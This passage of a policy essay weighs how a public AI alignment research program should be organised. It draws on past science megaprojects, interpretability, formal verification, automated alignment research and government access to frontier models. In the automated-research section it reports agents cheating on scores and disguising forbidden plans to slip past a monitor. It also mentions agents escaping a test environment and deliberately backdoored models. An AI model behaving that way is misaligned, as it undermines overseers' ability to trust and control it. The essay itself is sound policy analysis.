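| War on Cancer | Causes mostly unknown, apart from smoking | A cure; later, half the death rate by 2000 | $492 million in 1973, rising to $2 billion in 1993 | Target missed; major advances in biology; death rate fell after 1991 |
| NIH doubling | Established methods | Twice the budget in five years | $14 billion a year to $27 billion | No clear jump in output; a slump in grants |
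| Fusion | Reaction understood, control unproven | A demonstration plant between 1990 and 2005, if funded | Less than the plan's lowest path by the 1990s; over €20 billion for ITER | Ignition in 2022; no power plant |
| Human Brain Project | No accepted theory of how the brain works | A simulated human brain | About €600 million | Maps and shared tools; no simulated brain |
| Human Genome Project | Structure of DNA and a way to read it | The full sequence in 15 years for $3 billion | $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars | 92 percent of the sequence, two years early |

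The pattern fits the idea that money works best once a field has an agreed problem, but it rests on only five cases, which people remember largely because of how they ended. Advocates of new programs cite the genome and the moon landing, while skeptics cite cancer and fusion. Freeman and Van Reenen mention other bursts of American research spending, including the one that followed the Soviet Sputnik satellite in 1957 and a later program in nanotechnology. A fair test would follow every program above a certain size, including the ones nobody now discusses.

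Success also makes a science look as if it had been ready all along. The genome project looks like routine work today, but in 1990 nobody had the machines to finish it at the promised price. The date of judgment matters just as much. In the case of the cancer program, the death rate was higher in 1994 than in 1970, but by 2023 it had fallen substantially. The National Ignition Facility looked like a failure for ten years. None of the five programs had a comparison group, such as an otherwise identical country that spent the money slowly.

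### Which of these does alignment resemble?

Alignment today has most in common with cancer research in 1971. Its researchers hold rival theories of the problem, and "alignment" may cover several different problems, much as "cancer" covers many diseases. The virus program suggests that a government should not judge every approach by whether its central theory is right, because work on a mistaken theory can still produce useful tools. But cancer researchers could count deaths, a measure that did not depend on anyone's theory, while alignment researchers have no such count for the catastrophes they most want to prevent. Alignment researchers also have less time than cancer researchers, who could wait 20 years for the death rate to start falling.

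The largest gains against cancer came from reducing smoking, a known danger, while most of the research effort went into treatment. For AI, the equivalent of tobacco control would be limits on the most dangerous systems. The comparison is loose, since cigarettes have no benefits comparable to those of AI. Still, a government that funds alignment research would be unwise to rely on research alone.

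The NIH experience applies most directly to how fast a program should grow. An alignment program would draw on a small supply of trained people and lack the NIH's large workforce and experienced reviewers, so doubling in size could be more disruptive. Its funding would also depend on annual votes by legislatures. A slump might do more harm than it did at the NIH, because alignment researchers who lost their jobs could take well-paid work making AI more capable, while unemployed cancer biologists might simply leave science. Guaranteeing funding for later years would reduce that risk. The case for slow growth is weaker if powerful AI is close, because an efficient program that takes 20 years to mature could be too late.

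Like fusion, alignment may need large, expensive machines to test ideas that look good in theory, and its experts cannot promise when they will succeed. But fusion researchers have an agreed measure of progress, the ratio of energy released to energy supplied, and they know the reaction works because it powers the sun. Nobody has shown that people can reliably control an AI far more capable than they are. Frontier models also soon become outdated, while a fusion reactor remains useful for decades. ITER, which relies on parts from seven members and has fallen many years behind schedule, would be a poor template for an alignment project.

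The Human Brain Project is the closest example of how leadership can go wrong. One person's vision became the plan for a divided field, and the large sums involved gave researchers who disagreed a reason to fight it. Alignment researchers are also divided, so a single director with a strong theory could repeat the mistake. Alignment does have one important advantage, because researchers who have a model's weights can repeat an experiment exactly, which neuroscientists cannot do with a human brain.

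Parts of interpretability resemble the genome project more closely. A program could divide a model's components among many teams, publish the results immediately and measure how much of the model's behavior they explain. It could also spend early on better tools, as the genome project did. But unlike the letters of the genome, a model's components change whenever a company trains a new model, and researchers do not agree on which components to count.

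## Which alignment research could use thousands of people and large machines?

Research suits a megaproject if teams can work on separate parts at the same time, they need an expensive instrument they can share, their results can be combined, and they can tell when they have finished. The Human Genome Project met all four conditions. CERN meets the first three but has no end point, because each discovery in particle physics raises new questions. A crash program needs a clear end point more than a shared facility does, since a facility can stay useful for decades.

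The main branches of alignment research meet these conditions to very different degrees.

### Mapping the inside of a model

A language model processes text by computing long lists of numbers, called activations, in one layer after another. A single number usually contributes to many unrelated ideas, so researchers learn little from it alone. Instead, they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe a layer's activations as a combination of "features". This network may learn thousands or millions of features, but it must rebuild the original activations using only a few at a time. This limit pushes each feature toward a single meaning, such as legal language or a mistake in computer code.

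Researchers then find the passages that activate a feature most strongly, label the feature, and turn it up or down to see whether the model's behavior changes as they would expect from the label. Different teams can work on different layers, and anyone can reuse a finished autoencoder.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) reused 26 existing autoencoders for a small Google model, Gemma 2, one for each layer. Each had 16,384 features, or about 426,000 in total. Tracing which features contributed to the model's output took 10 hours on graphics chips (GPUs), and testing groups of features by changing them took about 240 hours. Because the autoencoders were already built, nearly all the computing went into checking what the features did.

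In December 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) released a larger set of tools, Gemma Scope 2, for every size of its Gemma 3 model. Making the tools involved storing about 110 petabytes of data. They have more than a trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers, about 37 times as many as the largest model they describe. Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2*, a website where people can explore the features, gives late January 2026 as the expected date for finishing the labels.

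*ScopeSAE* (2026) applied one method to four models and found 433 interpretable features in a model with half a billion parameters and 14,022 in one with 8 billion. The number of features grew 32-fold while the model grew 16-fold. If the same pattern held up to a trillion parameters, a rough estimate for a frontier model of that size would be nearly 6 million interpretable features. Spending ten minutes checking each feature's label would take one person about 540 working years and cost around $110 million at $200,000 a year.

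The computing might cost less. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one autoencoder on a language model took about 24 hours on a single chip. If a frontier model needed 100 autoencoders and each took 1,000 times as much computing, the total would be about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour.

These figures are guesses, because they extend a pattern from four small models to one 125 times larger than any of them. They also cover only a list of features, not how the features interact. Six million features form about 18 trillion pairs, so researchers could never test every interaction and would have to choose which to test. Even so, a labeled map of one frontier model's features would probably cost closer to a few hundred million dollars than many billions, and AI systems could do much of the labeling.

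It is less clear that such a map would make AI safer. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* mentions that the team behind the tools has made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Some practical uses of a model's internals have also not needed a map. In the experiments with AI researchers described below, agents made models harder to manipulate partly by editing a single pattern that controls refusals. A government could start by mapping a few medium-sized open-weight models, and pay for a map of a frontier model only if those maps helped researchers predict failures that ordinary tests missed.

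### Proving limits on what an AI can do

Another approach is to prove mathematically that an AI system's actions will stay within safe limits. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million (about $79 million) behind a program called Safeguarded AI that began with this aim.

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, explained why testing was not enough. An evaluation uses a finite set of questions. If it turns up a problem, developers have learned something definite, but if it turns up nothing, a user may still find a harmful prompt that nobody tried. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation, and proposed a "gatekeeper" with three parts:

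- **The world model** is a mathematical description of whatever the AI can affect. For an electricity grid, it would include the power stations, the lines and the range of likely demand.
- **The specification** defines what must not happen, usually as a probability. It might require the chance of a blackout on any given day to stay below one in 100,000.
- **The verifier** checks a proof that the AI's behavior, in that world model, meets the specification. AI systems can search for the proof, because the program that checks it is small enough for people to trust.

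During operation, a monitor would check whether the real grid still matched the world model, and a simpler backup controller would be ready to take over.

Dalrymple planned to build the mathematical tools, train AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result in an industry such as energy or telecommunications. His larger hope was that rival countries would agree to follow this safe route together. They might have good reason to do so if it took less than 15 years and offered more than 5 percent of the economic value of unrestricted AI.

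In early 2025 ARIA (2025) intended to give £18 million to a single organization for the machine-learning work, the middle part of the plan, but by November it had canceled the competition. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models were improving so quickly that many of the required abilities would probably arrive without the grant, and that the agency would more likely than not have chosen no winner.

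In May 2026 the program's new director, Ammann, published a revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*. Ammann moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools and gave up on early international agreement about gatekeepers. The program now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and will end in 2027.

Much of this work would suit a large program. Teams can prove separate parts of a system safe, a shared platform can store and check the proofs, and each proof either passes or fails. The world model is the difficult part, because a proof guarantees nothing about what the model leaves out. Engineers know the equations for a power grid, but nobody knows how to write equations for all the ways a conversation with a chatbot might harm someone. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the search for proofs, safety will depend more and more on specifications and assumptions that people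 have to audit.

ARIA was able to cancel the grant before paying for something that companies were about to produce anyway, because it could drop part of a program within weeks. A megaproject that needed the consent of a dozen governments would probably have spent the money.

### Making the surrounding software secure

Formal verification applies the same kind of proof to ordinary software. A proof can show that a program works on every possible input, while testing shows only that it works on the inputs someone tried. Even a function that takes two 64-bit numbers has more than 10³⁸ possible inputs, too many for any computer to test.

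The method has worked on real machines. Ammann cites HACMS, an American defense program that built vehicles with verified components. One component was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach). The components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including attacks on a helicopter that carries people.

Verified software limits the damage a misaligned AI can do by removing flaws it could exploit, but it doesn't change the AI's goals. The escape of OpenAI agents from their test environment in July 2026 showed why removing such flaws matters. Dalrymple's favored demonstration is a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, many of which now use the internet to send signals that once traveled through dedicated wires.

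Formal verification resembles the genome project more closely than any other work considered here. A program could list operating-system kernels, encryption libraries, network protocols and chip designs, and assign each to a team. Each team could build on what others have proved, and the proof checker would show when a component is finished.

The main obstacle has been labor, since the effort of writing proofs has grown faster than the size of the software. If the effort rises with the square of a program's length, verifying a program ten times as long would take 100 times the work. Splitting it into ten independent parts would reduce that to ten times, but critical software can rarely be divided so cleanly. AI systems that write proofs could reduce the labor, and Dalrymple expects AI companies to welcome the tools as training material, which raises the problem of capabilities spillover.

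A proof would still not stop an AI from tricking an employee into handing over a password. It also would not have prevented GPT-4's insider trade, because the simulated trading software followed the model's instructions exactly.

### Letting AI systems do the research

Automated alignment research could absorb more computing power than any of this, and its results have improved quickly. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a problem similar to the one people would face in supervising an AI smarter than themselves. The agents had to train a strong model using only error-prone labels from a weaker one. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels.

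Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. But when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a commercial-scale model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into accepting a harmful request). For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a short paper describing its idea, and submitted its code to an automated monitor. It then trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the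 result with the other agents.

The scoring was meant to prevent shortcuts. Each problem had three to five public tests, and for each test the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement the agent had achieved:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that rose from 60 to 80 percent would have closed half the gap. The agent's overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, so it fell to zero if any test showed no improvement. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly weakened the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They kept one more test hidden from the agents.

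On all ten problems, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each designing methods for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The contest was uneven because the people submitted only one or occasionally two ideas each and could not revise them after seeing a score, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The price difference is more informative. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the chips, and a person cost $150 an hour. At $4 an hour, a full run on one problem used less than $1,000 of agent time.

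The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases, they resubmitted the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in a few, an agent disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of these attempts became a reported method, although Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

In a final test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had raised the early version's score to 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. It used only about 2,400 training examples. But the score came from the same kind of audit whose results Sonnet was trying to improve, and it covered only the ten chosen failures.

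*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker results when nobody supplied a score. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one question per agent. One of the papers was about how to control the personas that language models adopt. The agents had six days, $3,000 for using the model and additional money for chips. The original authors graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a leading conference, and gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

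The two agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves, but their judgment was poor. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak experiments. When automated reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the work.

Both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so a better model does not explain the gap between their results. A separate run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two papers are a very small sample, the graders knew that an AI had written them, and newer models may do better. But more money would not have made these agents succeed, because each left about 60 percent or more of its model budget unspent.

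*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters more for alignment than for capabilities research. It distinguishes "crisp" tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from "fuzzy" ones, where people's judgment may be consistently wrong. A developer can measure whether a model has become better at mathematics, but cannot safely release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so somebody has to judge what indirect evidence implies. An AI that learns from human approval may become good at producing mistakes that people do not notice.

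Many studies would not help much if they shared a blind spot. Suppose ten studies each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in 10 billion. But if all ten use the same test, and there is a 5 percent chance that the test cannot detect the danger, that chance rises to at least 5 percent.

A government could therefore expand automated research on measurable failures now. The work is easy to divide, and a shared facility could supply agents, chips and hidden tests. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the scarce skill. Small-model experiments are already cheap, so the larger expense would be repeating the promising ones on models near the frontier, where at least one excellent result has failed to replicate.

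It is still unclear how much direction the agents need from people. Giving each agent a different starting point produced much better results in the earlier experiment, but human-written starting points made no difference in the later one.

### A library of deliberately flawed models

Both automated research and interpretability require models for practice. A government could build a library of model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws. One team would plant the flaws, and others would try to find or remove them without being told what they were. The library would also need normal models, to identify methods that report deception even where there is none.

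Researchers could share such a collection, and each addition would make it more useful. It would also let them compare methods based on rival theories. One laboratory might look for lies by reading a model's activations and another by questioning the model, and both could report how many planted lies they found and how many false alarms they raised. AI companies have little reason to build the collection themselves.

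Planting flaws in small models would cost very little. If each flaw took 30 minutes on one chip, as each training run did for Chen and colleagues, 1,000 models would need 500 chip-hours, or about $1,000 at $2 an hour. Most of the budget would go to paying people to invent realistic flaws and confirm that they were present, which can be difficult. For example, training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave in many other situations, but an agent in the study by Kirgis and colleagues found that copying only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

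The library's main weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident. A model that researchers trained to lie about one subject may represent the lie more simply than a model that learned to deceive over months of commercial training. Bowkis and colleagues class experiments on model organisms as indirect evidence whose relevance is hard to judge. The curators could reduce the problem by adding models whose flaws arose by accident, and by keeping part of the collection secret so that developers could not tune their methods to it.

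### Theory

Some alignment problems may need a new idea more than a bigger experiment. One example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Wentworth's imaginary researcher Alice failed to solve. Chen and colleagues left it out of their study because there was no existing test that an agent could use to check whether it had succeeded.

ARIA has supported this kind of work on a modest scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists more than a dozen theory teams, most of them in universities, working on subjects from probability and category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to the theory of learning. Their main joint product is meant to be about as long as a dissertation. Ammann hopes it will do for AI safety what Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model did for databases. The large industry that depends on Codd's model grew up after he proposed it.

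Theorists could use some more money, but they have no obvious use for a billion-dollar machine. AI systems may speed up the parts of their work that a computer can check, such as completing a proof, but will be less useful for deciding which theorem would matter as long as they show the judgment that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

### What a mixed program would contain

The table rates each kind of research by the four conditions for a megaproject.

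| Research | Divides into parts? | Shared instrument | Do results add up? | Test of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability maps | Yes, by layer and feature | Autoencoders and large computers | Partly; each new model needs a new map | Weak; a full list of labels may not predict behavior |
| Gatekeepers for AI systems | Proofs do; world models less easily | Platform for models and proofs | Yes, if the world models fit together | Clear for a proof, missing for the world model |
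| Verified software | Yes, by component | Proof tools and checkers | Yes | Clear |
| Automated work on measured failures | Yes | Agents, chips and hidden tests | Partly; fixing one failure can worsen another | Clear for each test, missing for alignment as a whole |
| Library of flawed models | Yes | The library itself | Yes | None, but it is useful at any size |
| Theory | Poorly | None | Sometimes | Clear for a proof, missing for its relevance |

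Verified software, the library and automated work on measured failures could all grow quickly. They would also be useful under several theories of what makes AI dangerous, which matters because researchers have not settled on one. Interpretability should get a large budget in stages, with each new map depending on what researchers learned from the last. The cost of the whole program would depend heavily on how many experiments it repeated on frontier models, and on whether companies lent those models or the government had to train its own.

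Theory needs protected funding more than it needs a large budget. A hundred teams with $1 million a year each would use only a tenth of a $1 billion annual budget, but their grants would be easy to cut whenever computing costs rose. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up* recounts how, in the 1990s, leading researchers who studied solids and liquids told Congress that a giant American particle accelerator would deprive their own field of money, and Congress canceled it. An alignment program could avoid some of that conflict by setting the share for small grants before it ordered any machines.

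It should also keep some money in reserve so that it could change course, as ARIA did, and fund whichever approach becomes practical, including one that is now only theoretical.

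## Would the program have to train its own frontier models?

Training frontier models could easily become the largest item in an alignment program's budget. Hammond's plan and the European one would both pay for it, while Ho and colleagues would have the program borrow models from companies. Whether borrowing is enough depends on what researchers want to learn and how much of a model its owner lets them see.

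### What each level of access allows

Alignment researchers of every school need to know whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. How much they can find out depends on their access to the model.

At the lowest level of access, a researcher can only send a model questions and read its answers. This is enough to measure how often the model fails and to compare one release with the next. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls such "black-box" access the minimum an auditor needs, because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. But rare failures are easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 conversations, a researcher who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, and would need about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. If the model recognizes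 tests and behaves better in them, asking more questions of the same kind will not help.

Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. The company keeps the weights and lets the customer query the altered model. A researcher can then test how little training it takes to remove a safeguard. Fine-tuning can also reveal an ability the model has been hiding, because a few good examples may bring it out. The researcher still can't see what changed inside the model, and the company can reject the examples, especially those needed to plant a dangerous trait on purpose.

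With access to a model's weights, researchers can look for an internal pattern that becomes active when the model recognizes a test, suppress it, and see whether the model starts to misbehave. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that such "white-box" access also lets auditors test a model's safeguards with stronger attacks. A company can provide this access on its own premises so that the weights never leave the building. But the company would choose the visiting researchers and might want to approve what they publish, and other laboratories could not repeat the experiment.

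To learn how the model came to recognize tests, researchers need more than the finished weights. They need what Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the methods and the company's own test results. Checkpoints, the copies of the weights that developers save during training, would be especially useful. Researchers could use them to find out when the model first recognized a test and what it was learning at the time.

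Researchers can use open-weight models for any experiment that needs only the finished weights. Anyone can repeat the work, and no company can take back a downloaded copy. But most developers of these models keep their training data and checkpoints private, so researchers can't trace how training shaped the model.

Researchers who train small models control that history completely. They can train two models that differ in one respect, such as whether the training text describes AI safety tests, and see whether only one of them learns to recognize a test. They can afford to repeat the experiment many times. But a small model may be incapable of the behavior they want to study, and results may not carry over to larger models, as happened with one of the best ideas from Wen and colleagues' agents.

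Training its own frontier model would give the program full control over a model with frontier capabilities. Researchers could examine the model during training, then go back to a checkpoint and change a decision. But the program could not afford many controlled comparisons, since five versions of a $1 billion model would cost $5 billion. It would do better to train the model once up to a late stage and repeat only the end. If that final stage accounts for a tenth of the cost, running it ten different ways would cost as much as one complete training run.

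Most alignment training comes near the end of a model's development. Many experiments that seem to require a government-built frontier model therefore need only a company's base model, which has learned from a huge amount of text but has not yet had the training that shapes its behavior. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. Companies rarely give outsiders access to such models. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the more access an auditor has, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

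### Does it matter that open-weight models are behind?

Open-weight models are the cheapest substitute for a public frontier model. In a 2026 AI Security Institute comparison on cyber tasks, two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's index, which combines many kinds of tests, put the average gap at about three months in late 2025.

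These figures compare release dates, so they leave out the time companies spend working with a model before release. That time can matter for safety. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them not yet released, had escaped from a test environment, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Outsiders who had only the best open-weight models could not have studied the unreleased model.

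For research on methods, though, a lag of a few months seldom matters. A two-year study that started with the newest closed model would be working with an outdated one long before it finished. The difference in scale is also modest. At the rate Bengio and colleagues give, the cost of training a frontier model rises by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 in four to seven months. The best methods Chen and colleagues reported still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used. That is some reason to expect results from open-weight models to carry over to closed ones, although those experiments used small models and a model's cost is not the same as its size.

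The lag matters more to a testing agency, which must decide whether a particular new model is safe to release. It would also matter more if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, because models released six months apart might then be very different. In November 2026 UK AISI told the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months."

According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the same letter said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems. Access to today's best closed model would not remove this difficulty, because those systems do not exist yet. For alignment research, the gap between any current model and those systems is probably a bigger problem than the gap between open-weight and closed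 models.

A public program that relied on open-weight models would also not control their supply. Developers could stop releasing them, or a government could restrict them. The program could keep using the copies it had, but those would gradually fall further behind the frontier.

### The case for public training

Access to companies' existing models would not be enough for experiments that need a model nobody has trained. If a dangerous trait forms early, while a model is learning from ordinary text, researchers may have to train a new model from scratch on different text to find out why. For example, they might leave out every story about an AI that deceives its makers. Companies have little commercial reason to train a large model this way, especially if it would be less useful to customers.

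The same is true of unusual designs. Suppose a new kind of model is much easier to understand and performs only 5 percent worse than an ordinary one when both are small. The gap might stay at 5 percent as the models grow, or it might reach 40 percent. Only a large training run would show which, and developers are discouraged from paying for one because their competitors could use the results for free.

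Advocates of public training also want independence from companies. A company that lends a model to a public laboratory can choose which model to lend, set conditions and end the arrangement. Even if it does none of these things, scientists who rely on its support might hesitate to publish something that embarrasses it. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government, while OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the wider biosecurity program, according to Eastern Eye.

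### When Britain lost access to a model

A government's access to models can change quickly, as Britain's testing arrangements show. UK AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), it was the only non-American government body to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in spring 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June that the institute had also seen Anthropic's Fable model before release. That month, Washington briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to both models.

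Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported on September 9 that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model, Mythos 5.1, to UK AISI for testing. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have the model. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had access to it. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so the confirmed lack of access was limited to one model from one company.

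Politico reported on September 24 that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* identifies Politico's unnamed sources as a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter. The official said the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

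A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Publicly, the British government said only that UK AISI continued to work closely with the American government and the companies. Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 at least two weeks before Politico's story, but it is unclear from the public statements whether the White House request was the reason.

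On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. In a speech on October 12, Narayan said the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list them all. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him describing the talks with Washington as an effort "to retain access". The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

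Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access returned after 17 days, which is exactly the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The institute had been without Mythos 5.1 for longer, and Narayan's announcement left unclear whether the institute ever received that model. Outsiders cannot easily check, because the government gives no running commentary on the models it tests, as it told Parliament in January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

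A delay of a few weeks can be decisive for a testing agency. UK AISI published its findings on the first Mythos model six days after Anthropic announced it, and a report three weeks later would have been less useful. Alignment researchers could usually wait that long, but they would struggle to plan a study of several years around a model that a company or a foreign government could withdraw at any time. Asked whether the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome."

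The episode is a stronger argument for public training in Britain than in the United States, where most of the leading companies are based and the government can pressure them directly. But a British program would have much less money, and it would probably train its model on American-designed chips, so it would depend on the United States for hardware instead of models. That would be somewhat safer, because it is harder to take back a chip than to cut off online access to a model.

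### The case against public training

If training costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a program that trained a new frontier model every year would pay about $1 billion in 2027, $3.5 billion in 2028 and $12 billion in 2029, or nearly $17 billion over three years. Growth may slow before then, and the program could use its data centers for other research between runs. Even so, the entire £1.6 billion ($2.1 billion) that the British government has announced for AI companies and hardware in Britain would pay for only the first run and about a third of the second.

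The program would also own a leading model only briefly. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the frontier, researchers could download an equally capable model for free within about half a year. The program's model would still have its checkpoints and complete training records, which the downloaded one would probably lack. But much smaller models can have complete records too.

Staff may be even harder to find than money. UK AISI has more than a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), while the leading AI companies employ thousands of people. The institute has recruited well despite paying less than the private sector, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn it against overstretching its technical staff and list funding research among the jobs it should avoid. Training a frontier model would demand far more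 of the same staff. They would spend months at a time repairing data pipelines and replacing failed chips, with little time left for alignment.

A program that trained its own frontier model would also have to protect it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told the Guardian that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A government might do better with a classified site, but the program would still give spies another set of valuable weights to target. Tight security would also work against the program's purpose. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how treating a technology as an existential threat tends to leave decisions about it to fewer people and reduce disclosure. Outside scientists could therefore find it harder to get into a government's laboratory than a company's.

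Finally, training its own frontier models would make the program another frontier developer. Rival governments could not be sure that it would use the models only for safety research, and they might speed up their own work. Companies might be less willing to share information with a potential competitor. These objections apply most strongly to Hammond's plan to train models more powerful than any on the market. Training models slightly less capable than the companies' would alarm rivals less, but the program could often use an existing open-weight model instead.

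### Better access without a public frontier model

A government could require companies to provide access. UK AISI has no legal power to do this, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing that would take legislation. In November 2026 Burnham was still relying on persuasion. He asked companies to be transparent and offered them UK AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The European Union's AI Act goes further and lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model, including the source code, to evaluate it. But the Commission can use this power only to check compliance or investigate serious risks, so it would not help a scientist with an open-ended question.

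A law requiring access for alignment research would have to specify the kind of access. Otherwise, a company could comply by letting researchers type questions into a finished product. The most valuable requirement would be access to a base model and some of its checkpoints, perhaps held at a secure site and released to approved researchers several months after the commercial launch. The delay would make the material less valuable to competitors and do little harm to most alignment research.

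British law would work less well than American law for obtaining models from companies, because the US government could tell a company to withhold a model that the British government had demanded. The company would then have to disobey one of the governments or stop selling the model in Britain.

Companies have also offered outsiders access. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Semafor reported that Anthropic had promised "wide-ranging access" to an institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. Evaluators inside a company could watch a model develop and learn about unpublished failures, which work on open-weight models would not reveal.

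However, the pledges are voluntary. Evaluators judge whether a company is managing its risks, while an alignment researcher may need two years to study a question unrelated to the next release. A government could pay for research posts alongside the evaluators if the companies agreed in advance on what the researchers could publish.

Public infrastructure can make open-weight models much more useful. Many university researchers cannot afford the chips to run the largest ones. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University with $9 million from the US National Science Foundation, runs such models on shared computers. Researchers send it code that reads or changes a model's activations while the model runs, and get back the results. A company could in principle put a closed model on a similar system without handing over the weights. It would need to limit what researchers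 could take away, because enough detailed measurements might help someone copy the model.

A government could study questions about the whole training process by training a model well below the frontier. In 2025 two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center released Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, with its weights, checkpoints and instructions for reconstructing its training data. Outsiders can follow how it learned, which they can't do with a commercial model. Apertus wasn't designed as an alignment experiment, but a program could use the same approach to train several versions of a model that differed in one respect.

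Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is pursuing a design that companies have had little reason to develop. The nonprofit began in 2025 with about $30 million in donations, a small fraction of the cost of a frontier model. Its researchers can test the basic idea on that budget. They may later need a much larger run to learn whether their system stays honest as it becomes more capable, and a public program could pay for that run once smaller versions had succeeded.

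This would be a better reason to train a large model than a general wish to own one. Another would be good evidence that a danger arises early in the training of very large models, if companies also refused to share their checkpoints. Until one of these conditions holds, researchers would probably learn more if the program spent $1 billion on a hundred models at $10 million each and kept a complete record of how each one learned.

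## Would publicly funded safety research make AI more capable?

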